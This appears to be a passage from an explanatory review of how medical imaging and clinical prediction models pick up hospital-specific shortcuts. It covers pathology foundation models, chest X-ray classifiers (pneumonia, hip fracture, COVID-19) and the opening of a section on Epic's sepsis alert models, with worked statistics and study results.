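| UNI | 100,000 slides | 100% | 98% | 0.11 |
| Hibou-L | More than 1 million slides | 100% | 97% | 0.01 |
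| Phikon | 6,000 slides | 100% | 96% | 0.01 |

All 20 pathology models recognised tumour better than DINOv2-B did, but 12 of them had a lower robustness index. Pretraining on tissue evidently taught these models about both tumours and hospitals, and in more than half of them it added more information about hospitals than about tumours.

The number of hospitals in the training data does not explain the differences either. Phikon was trained on slides from the many hospitals in TCGA and has one of the lowest scores, whereas Virchow2's slides all came from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. But Virchow2 had about 500 times as many slides, so this comparison does not show that a variety of hospitals doesn't help. A large number of slides does not guarantee a high score, as Hibou-L shows.

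The index has a weakness that Grisi and colleagues found in the same data. With k = 11, most patches have no SO or OS neighbours at all, because their nearest neighbours share both class and hospital. Only 10% to 46% of the patches counted towards a pathology model's score, and each model's score rested on different patches. The researchers therefore propose a measure that gives every patch a score. It compares the average distance to the five nearest OS patches, d_OS, with the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, d_SO:

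margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A patch has a positive margin when the same tissue from another hospital lies closer to it than different tissue from the same hospital. The two measures rank the models almost identically, and DINOv2-B still has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20. But the margins also show how many patches are at risk, meaning those with a margin of zero or less. These made up 13% of patches for Virchow2, even though its median of 0.20 was the joint highest, and 99% for Hibou-L.

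### Tying the diagnosis to the hospital by degrees

A classifier doesn't have to use all the information in its features, and a hospital signature is a useful shortcut only if the disease is more common at some training hospitals than at others. The harm should therefore depend on how strongly the diagnosis is correlated with the hospital in the training data.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with whole slides in September 2026. Kömen and colleagues had designed a similar experiment for patches. The strength of the tie between diagnosis and hospital is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (as closely related as possible):

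V = √( χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

M is the number of training slides, and |Y| and |H| are the numbers of diagnoses and hospitals. O is the number of slides with a given combination of diagnosis and hospital, and E is the number expected if the two were unrelated. For example, a set of 200 slides might have 100 with cancer and 100 healthy, with 100 slides from each of two hospitals. E is then 50 for each of the four combinations. If Hospital A supplied 75 of the cancer slides and 25 of the healthy ones, χ² is 4 × 25²/50 = 50, and V is √(50/200) = 0.5. If Hospital A supplied all the cancer slides, V is 1.

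An invented classifier shows what to expect. Suppose each slide has two features, both with a random variation of 1 standard deviation. The first averages +2 for diseased slides and −2 for healthy ones. The second says nothing about disease and averages +b at Hospital A and −b at Hospital B. A standard linear classifier learns from unlimited slides, half of them diseased and half from each hospital. Its accuracy on new slides for which disease and hospital are unrelated is as follows:

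| V in the training data | Weak signature (b = 1) | Strong signature (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.75 | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 54.1% |

The second feature alone would identify the hospital correctly 84% of the time with the weak signature and 99.9% of the time with the strong one. At V = 0, neither signature harms performance. At V = 1, diagnosis and hospital match perfectly in the training data, so the classifier weights each feature by how well it separates the two groups. With the strong signature, it relies mostly on the hospital feature and misclassifies 92% of the patients whose hospital was paired with the other diagnosis in training. With the weak signature, it relies mostly on the disease feature and classifies most of these patients correctly.

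Carretero and colleagues used six foundation models and four sets of slides, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. They raised V from 0 to 1 in five steps, kept the number of training slides the same and drew ten random training sets at each step. The test slides came from the same two hospitals, with diagnosis and hospital always unrelated. For each model, they plotted balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) against V and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all five steps. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results with the simpler of two methods for combining patches into a slide:

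| Model | Skin: benign or malignant | Lymph node: metastasis or none | Breast: two cancer types | Lung: two cancer types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88% | 79% | 89% | 84% |
| KEEP | 82% | 55% | 86% | 83% |
| Virchow2 | 89% | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| UNI2-h | 88% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| H-optimus-1 | 82% | 56% | 65% | 67% |
| Kaiko | 83% | 62% | 62% | 63% |

Accuracy fell as V rose for all the models and data sets, steeply in most cases. The main exceptions were CONCH and KEEP, which stayed accurate on breast cancer even at high V. Both models learnt from images and text. Descriptions of tissue usually mention the disease and not the colour of the stain, so training on them may have strengthened the disease features relative to the hospital ones.

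The area reflects both how well a model recognises the disease and how much the signature misleads it. KEEP's 55% for lymph nodes may mean that it detects small metastases poorly even when V is 0. Some samples were also small, with only 39 slides of the rarer breast cancer type.

To separate the two, Grisi and colleagues divided each model's loss by its accuracy above chance at V = 0, for 20 models on patches from three data sets. Models with a higher median margin lost less (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93), and the bounded robustness index predicted the loss about equally well. The correlations for the margin were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) on patches from hospitals outside the training data. Accuracy there also depends on how unfamiliar the new slides look, which V does not measure. A signature that is harmless at V = 0 in this experiment could therefore still shift a model's scores at a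 third hospital.

### Correcting the features

Developers can leave the foundation model alone and adjust its features afterwards. ComBat, a method from gene-expression research, estimates how far each hospital shifts and stretches every feature, and then reverses both changes. In simplified form, with f for the original feature, γ_s for the shift at hospital s and δ_s for the stretching,

corrected feature = (f − γ_s) / δ_s.

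Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to all 48 combinations of model, data set and method for combining patches. The area score fell in 34 of them and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. ComBat improved the score in nine of the 12 combinations for lymph nodes but lowered it in 11 of the 12 for breast cancer. The largest loss, 8.5 points, was for KEEP on breast cancer, where the original features had worked well.

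One likely reason is that a hospital's average reflects its patients as well as its stain. In the invented example with V = 0.5, Hospital A has three-quarters of the diseased slides, so its average for the disease feature is higher than Hospital B's. Subtracting each hospital's average would remove a quarter of the average difference between diseased and healthy slides. At V = 1, it would remove the whole difference. ComBat can preserve such differences by taking the diagnoses into account. But at V = 1 the diagnosis and the hospital are the same variable, so no calculation on those data can separate their effects. Carretero and colleagues did not test whether this caused the losses.

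Kömen and colleagues had more success with corrections of this kind, which substantially reduced hospital-driven errors in PathoROB. Some loss of performance between hospitals remained even when they combined stain normalisation with feature correction.

Discrepancy minimisation methods make the features of different hospitals statistically alike. One of them is CORAL, which did worse than ordinary training at the fifth hospital in Camelyon17. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tried the simplest version on 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals. They subtracted each hospital's average features from those of its slides, trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth. Ten slides without diagnoses were enough to estimate a new hospital's average.

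The subtraction gives every hospital the same average features, but the average AUC for detecting cancer rose by less than 0.01 with most ways of combining patches. With the researchers' own method, it rose from 0.820 to 0.827, which could be due to chance.

This suggests that the cancer classifier made little use of the differences between the hospitals' averages. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers computed the AUC separately at each hospital. As with the rescanned breast cancer slides, shifting every score at a hospital by the same amount leaves its AUC unchanged but can put many slides on the wrong side of a threshold.

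Subtracting each hospital's average also affects which threshold works best. Cancer was present in 49% of the slides at one Korean hospital and in 29% to 37% at the others. The average slide at the first hospital therefore looks more like cancer, and subtracting it makes all of that hospital's slides look healthier than they are. With one method for combining patches, average accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.4% after the subtraction, though the AUC hardly changed. Differences in prevalence may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

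### Fine-tuning the model itself

The alternative is to train the foundation model further so that its features carry a weaker signature. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, did this with ten models and raised the average bounded index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its features for lymph node patches clustered by scanner. The three Dutch hospitals with the same scanner formed one cluster, and the other two each formed their own. After fine-tuning, patches from different hospitals were mixed and the main division was between tumour and normal tissue, even though the fine-tuning had used no slides from these hospitals.

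Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the final features cannot achieve as much as fine-tuning the model. They tested how well the features from each layer of H-optimus-0 could match images of the same tissue from different scanners. After fine-tuning, the model reached a given level of matching about eight layers earlier, so fine-tuning had changed more than the final features. However, they did not compare it with a feature correction such as ComBat. They work for a company, Waiv, and have not disclosed their training method, so others cannot check or repeat it.

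*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), published in November, describes its method in full. The training images show the same pieces of tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, and software has aligned them so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all 91 versions. Each training step uses two versions and 900 locations. For a patch from one version, the model has to pick out the same location among the 900 patches from the other. Because all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, the model can identify the match only from the tissue.

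The training penalty for location i is, apart from some extra weighting of similar tissues,

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where s_ij is the similarity between the features of patch i in the first version and patch j in the second, and τ is 0.07. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match. If the correct patch has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 899 have 0.6, that probability is only 7%. If training lowers the others to 0.3, it rises to 85%. The model therefore has to give matching tissue similar features and keep different tissues well apart.

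The method adds adjustable numbers equal to less than 5% of the model's size and needs only 100 to 200 training steps. The average bounded index rose for all seven models, by 0.048 (Virchow2) to 0.366 (Phikon-v2). These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the index to decide which training step to keep, so results on other tests are more informative. The average AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks from another collection, CPTAC, rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. Calibration worsened for four of the seven, so a hospital that relied on the predicted risks might not benefit.

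### Lost shortcuts and lost biology

de Jong and colleagues anticipated the objection that a foundation model ought to represent the hospital, since slides from different hospitals really do look different, and that later steps can remove it. They replied that a clean removal is probably impossible. Hospitals treat different patients, so the features that identify a hospital overlap with those that describe disease. That is a good reason to build models with weaker signatures, but fine-tuning may also remove some of the disease information along with the signature.

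In the November fine-tuning study, scores on TCGA-uniform, a set of TCGA patches for classifying cancer types, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five percentage points on average. This could mean that the models became worse at recognising cancer types or that they relied less on hospital signatures. TCGA uses a separate site code for each combination of institution and cancer type, so a model that recognises how slides from one code look can identify the cancer type without examining the cells. If the original models did this, the lower scores measure their ability to recognise cancer more accurately. The gains on CPTAC fit that explanation.

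Other results suggest that the fine-tuned models lost some biological information. They also did slightly worse on PathoROB's TCGA patches, where the share of neighbours with the same class fell by one to three percentage points. Classes and hospitals are balanced in those patches, so losing a shortcut is a less likely explanation. The training method could be responsible, because patches with different stains come from adjacent tissue sections, which do not contain exactly the same cells, and the model learns to ignore those real differences along with the stain.

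The study's experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Putting all of a site's patients in either the training set or the test set, as Howard and colleagues did, would help to do so. If the original models lost their five-point advantage on sites they had not trained on, the advantage probably came from recognising the sites. If they kept it, the fine-tuning probably removed something that helps to identify cancer.

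## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

A neural network can recognise which hospital took a chest X-ray. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a pneumonia model can score highly on their combined data just by recognising the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sites: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

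| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 | 14,515 | 39 |
| Prevalence | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

Pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, partly because its patients were sicker. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable bedside machines, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling rules were also looser than those at the other two sites. A program labelled its images from the radiologists' reports and counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

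The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only as an external test. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
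| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between internal and external tests and found a significant drop in three. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did worse at the other site. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but with only 39 cases there, the test could easily have missed a drop. The 95% interval for the NIH network at Indiana ran from 0.64 to 0.81.

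Some hospitals' images are also harder for any network. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, but even the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, just 0.033 higher than the Mount Sinai network. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network scored 0.107 lower than the local one.

The third significant drop was the joint network's, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana. This is the study's most quoted result, and it is easy to misread. The network scored slightly higher at Indiana than at either hospital whose X-rays it was trained on (0.805 and 0.733), so the pooled score overstated its performance at all three hospitals.

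### Where the 0.931 came from

A pooled AUC also compares patients from different hospitals, and here those comparisons dominate. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. If the prevalences were the same as in the full data, Mount Sinai supplied about 2,872 cases and 5,516 non-cases, and NIH about 266 cases and 21,796 non-cases. Multiplying each hospital's share of the cases by each hospital's share of the non-cases gives these four kinds of pair:

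| Case from | Non-case from | Share of pairs | Correct if ranked by hospital alone | Correct with the joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 100% | At least 98% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | Unknown |

A program that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets the first row right and half of each of the next two. Its AUC is 0.730 + (0.185 + 0.068)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program on the actual images and got 0.861.

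The 98% in the table is calculated from the published AUCs. Pairs within a hospital contribute 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.20, to the pooled AUC. The other 0.73 must come from pairs that span two hospitals, which make up only 74.7% of all pairs. Even if the network ranked every pair in the last row correctly, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs in the first row correctly.

The same calculation for the network trained only at Mount Sinai gives about 90% for the first row. That network could not have learned that the hospitals differ in prevalence, so it probably ranked Mount Sinai's patients higher because their X-rays looked worse. Training on both hospitals raised the pooled AUC from 0.862 to 0.931, and less than 0.002 of that gain came from better ranking within either hospital.

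The pooled test also understated the rate of false alarms at each hospital. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the network would catch 95% of the cases. The joint network then flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled images, compared with 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at both NIH and Indiana. At Indiana, only 1.3% of the flagged images showed pneumonia, so staff would have had to check about 77 flagged images to find one case.

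### How a network recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the site each X-ray came from. It correctly classified 22,050 of the 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of the 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

To find out which parts of the images revealed their source, they divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 squares and calculated how strongly each square pointed to NIH. The corners were especially informative because they often contained the metal letter for left or right. But the network did not need the letter, since on average 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest this is because hospitals take, process and compress images differently. However, the squares aren't completely separate, because the network's calculation for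 each one also draws on the surrounding area.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this more directly by removing parts of the image. They took 100,000 X-rays from each of four public collections: NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They gave all the images the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches. A network still named the right collection 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 99.0% of the time when everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels was blacked out.

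Even thin white outlines of the organs on a black background were enough for 88.6% accuracy. Outlines contain no grey levels, so part of the signature must lie in the shapes. The collections may differ in their patients or in their share of bedside images, which make the heart look larger. Alternatively, the software that drew the outlines may have made different errors on each collection. A public collection also isn't quite the same as a hospital, because the people who prepared the files for release made their own choices about contrast and resolution.

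A network can recognise departments too. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The Fujifilm images carried distinctive text, and the hospital's archive stored them with black and white reversed.

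Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a network could in principle use the department as a shortcut within a single hospital. This would have helped little here, because more than nine in ten of these images came from the wards, and ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51. How easily a network recognises a source is a poor guide to how much it gains from it, as the experiments with tissue slides also showed.

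*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* (2018), a blog post by Zech, examines individual predictions using heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that raised or lowered the predicted risk. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the network responded to the heart but also to the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. In a patient with pneumonia, the lower edges of the image raised the risk most, and two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. The predicted risk was still among the highest 2.5% in the data set, so the network got the right answer largely without the sign that a radiologist would look for.

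A few heat maps are weak evidence, though, because the method is unreliable. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and compared their heat maps with radiologists' outlines at Stanford. With the better network, the brightest point fell inside the outlined area for 58% of the findings, compared with 89% for single points marked by radiologists.

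The researchers also tested whether a positive call was more likely to be correct when the heat map was concentrated on the chest. For one network, this made almost no difference at NIH, but in Hanoi calls with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct. Combining the heat map's concentration with the network's confidence never noticeably improved the detection of errors, and in Hanoi it made detection worse. A hospital therefore can't rely on heat maps to detect when a model is using the wrong part of the picture.

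### Changing only the prevalence

Mount Sinai, NIH and Indiana differ in patients, machines and labels, so comparing results between them leaves several possible explanations for a difference in performance. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The groups differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana images.

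| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC (pooled) | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The third column shows the formula's results for a model that predicts from the hospital alone, assuming that the test patients had the same prevalences as the training patients. When the prevalences were equal, identifying the hospital was no help, and the network did about equally well on the internal test and at Indiana. As the prevalences moved apart, the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more cases, and the AUC at Indiana fell.

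This is the study's strongest evidence of a shortcut. All five networks had the same design and were trained on the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall number of cases. If Indiana's images were simply harder, the balanced network should also have done worse there, but it didn't. Better detection of pneumonia also can't easily explain an internal gain of 0.16 that disappears at a third hospital.

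The internal AUC was higher when Mount Sinai had most of the cases (0.899) than when NIH did (0.849), although the hospital alone is equally informative in both groups. This is probably because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker in general, so the hospital signature and the signs of illness pointed to the same patients when Mount Sinai had most of the cases, but partly conflicted when NIH did.

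The evidence that the shortcut harmed performance at Indiana is weaker than the evidence that it inflated the internal score. The 95% interval for the AUC at Indiana was 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced network and 0.55 to 0.73 for the network with the lowest AUC, so the intervals overlap considerably. All four unbalanced networks did worse there than the balanced one, but they were all tested on the same 39 cases, so an unusual set of patients could have affected all of them.

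Moving the cases between hospitals also changed the examples of pneumonia that the networks learnt from. When Mount Sinai had 99% of the cases, almost all the examples came from very ill patients and were labelled using Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia. Neither was true of Indiana's data, and this mismatch, rather than the shortcut, may explain some of the fall in performance there.

The original joint network was trained on hospitals with a 28-fold difference in pneumonia prevalence, yet its score of 0.815 was the best at Indiana. It had about 11,000 pneumonia images to learn from, compared with roughly 700 cases in each artificial group. A network can evidently learn a shortcut and real signs of disease at the same time, and with enough cases it may learn the real signs well enough to work at other hospitals.

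### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Some of the same researchers built the hip-fracture network whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after careful matching. Their paper, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, networks could identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

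The researchers then built a model that used only facts about the hospital's routine that staff knew when they took the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. It reached an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the result. A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture orders the X-ray differently, so these facts reflect much of what the doctor already thinks.

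This creates a problem even if the hospital never changes. A doctor may consider a patient's age and recent fall, then treat the network's score as independent evidence, although the network has partly inferred the same facts from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor by combining the network's score with the patient's details as if the two were unrelated. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the doctor could not tell which facts they had counted twice.

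The researchers repeated the matching with a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, but its AUC stayed at 0.99. This test was less strict because they had fewer variables to match on. Still, a model that depended mainly on the patient's age or the scanner would be unlikely to score 0.99 on patients matched for such variables.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found a similar dependence in chest X-ray models. They estimated how likely each patient was to have a disease before the X-ray. When they matched or reweighted the patients so that this estimate was no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the models performed worse. The models also tended to do worse among patients whose estimated risk was already high, who are often the patients for whom a doctor most needs the X-ray to make the diagnosis.

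### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. Hospitals had released few COVID-19 images, so developers often took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. Disease and source then matched perfectly, which is the worst case for shortcut learning because a network could separate the two groups by recognising the source alone.

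DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Their first data set combined 408 positive images, collected from scientific articles and websites, with more than 112,000 negative images from NIH. In the second, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several. Networks trained on the first data set did very well on new images from it but lost about half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second also did much worse on the first, so using hospitals from one region had not solved the problem.

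The researchers tested some other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler networks lost as much. The loss also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it.

The researchers then edited the images. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and lowered them for the positive image by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

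An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If sicker patients get bedside X-rays at every hospital, a network that recognises bedside X-rays will do well in an external test too. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts of this kind.

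Better data collection can reduce the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search of four COVID-19 image collections, using networks that were each built to respond to one shortcut. The search found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled. It found neither difference in the three collections assembled by medical professionals, though these could still contain other shortcuts.

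### Different meanings of the same label

Hospitals can also disagree about what counts as pneumonia. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that such disagreements matter more for chest X-rays than differences between the images. They trained networks on several public collections and tested each network on the others. The networks still recognised enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and fluid around the lungs (effusion) well. For pneumonia, the network trained on the NIH collection did poorly on the others, and the other networks did poorly on the NIH collection but well on the remaining ones.

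Cohen and colleagues argue that if the images were the main problem, the models would do poorly on every finding, yet they did well on more than half. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a difference in image quality could also affect some findings more than others. An enlarged heart is a large, simple shape that is still visible when the scanner changes, while a faint shadow in the lung may not be.

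Cohen and colleagues have more direct evidence from NIH images that other groups had relabelled. For pneumonia, the old and new labels had an F1 score as low as 10%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 100% means perfect agreement. The low score mostly reflects how much broader the new definition is. The new label came from a competition in which radiologists marked any opacity in the lung, which Cohen and colleagues treated as pneumonia. If one rule calls 2% of images positive and a broader rule calls 32% positive, including all of the first group, F1 is only 2 × 2/(2 + 32), or 12%. The difference is still a serious problem for a model that has learnt one definition and has to work under the other.

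Experts applying the same definition disagree less. Three readers who labelled some of the NIH images for opacity were not unanimous on 10% of them. Two programs that extracted labels from the same Boston reports gave different labels for at most 0.6% of the clear positives and negatives. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs are not the main problem, although both programs could make the same mistake.

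*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of a labelling mistake. A Boston radiologist wrote that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the labelling program labelled the image as pneumonia because the report contained the word. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the Boston and Stanford labels disagreed with many of them.

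### Tests of newer models

Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven kinds of network on each of the four large collections and tested them on all four. They used only images in which the beam entered from the back, so differences between bedside and standing X-rays should matter less. The table gives the average AUC of the seven networks over six labels, including pneumonia, effusion and "no finding".

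| Trained on | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Boston | Tested on NIH | Tested on Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Alicante | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The networks all performed well on X-rays from the hospital where they were trained, but several results at other hospitals were close to chance. With thresholds set at the training hospital, the networks often flagged nearly every patient elsewhere. One network trained at NIH had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% in Boston.

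These losses are probably larger than differences between hospitals alone would cause. Chapagai and colleagues also trained networks on NIH images and tested them on Stanford images, but their average AUCs were 0.80 and 0.82, compared with Rafferty and Rajan's 0.51. Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' labels and a somewhat different list of findings, but that hardly explains the whole gap. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, and their results varied widely. When they trained on Stanford images and tested on Alicante images, the AUC was 0.54 with one design and 0.88 with another. Something in how they prepared the images or trained the networks may have made the networks unusually poor at reading images from other hospitals.

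Large pretrained models also seem to respond to where an X-ray came from, as they do with tissue slides. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each one treated as most alike. When two models each picked the ten images closest to a given X-ray, their picks had fewer than one image in common on average. Their agreement depended more on the source collection and beam direction than on the findings in the image.

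Varying the training images helps with X-rays, as it did with stain colour. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) had a language model choose distortions, such as changes of geometry, contrast and sharpness, for networks trained at Stanford. Retraining with these distortions raised the AUC on NIH images more than a standard set of distortions did.

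The November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues gives the most encouraging results for ranking. Over eight shared findings, the average AUC of their DenseNet-121 network fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, showed the same pattern. The Hanoi labels probably contain fewer errors, because five radiologists had agreed on them, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from reports. The rise may therefore not mean that the networks read Vietnamese X-rays better.

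The thresholds carried over much less well. At the threshold chosen at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of oedema cases there but only about one of the 121 at Stanford. Its sensitivity for enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%. Its AUCs for both findings were still above 0.82, so sick patients usually scored higher than healthy ones, but most of them scored below the threshold. Sensitivity for other findings rose. The vision transformer detected 50% of cases of collapsed lung tissue at NIH and 70% at Stanford, although it detected no oedema cases at Stanford.

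## Sepsis alerts: one model, different results by hospital

In sepsis, a patient's reaction to an infection makes organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast heart rate, are also common in patients without sepsis. Many hospitals therefore use software that estimates each patient's risk throughout the stay and alerts staff when that risk passes a threshold.

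The American health-record software company Epic Systems makes the most thoroughly tested of these models. Epic said in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The first version had AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals, and the second had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. Some of this variation comes from differences between the hospitals' patients, and some from how researchers define sepsis and which scores they count.

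### What an alert model reads and when it scores

The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 encounters (hospital stays or emergency department visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The inputs include antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat an infection can change the score.

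Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. Its inputs are the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier hospital visits. A health system can train this version on its own records before switching it on.

Both versions calculate a new score every 15 to 20 minutes. A patient who stays for a day may have nearly 100 scores but only one outcome, sepsis or no sepsis, so researchers have to decide how to compare the scores with the outcome. Most use the patient's highest score before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed it, before discharge. This resembles how alerts work, because staff get one the first time a score passes the threshold. The alternative is to treat every score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis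 began within a set period, for example the next four hours.

Using the highest score puts hospitals with long stays at a disadvantage. If each score of a patient without sepsis had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a patient with 11 scores would have a 10% chance of at least one false alert, and a patient with 93 scores would have a 61% chance. The median numbers of scores per patient at two of the health systems that tested the second version were 11 and 93. A real patient's successive scores are similar to one another, so the true difference is smaller, but longer stays still give more opportunities for a false alert.

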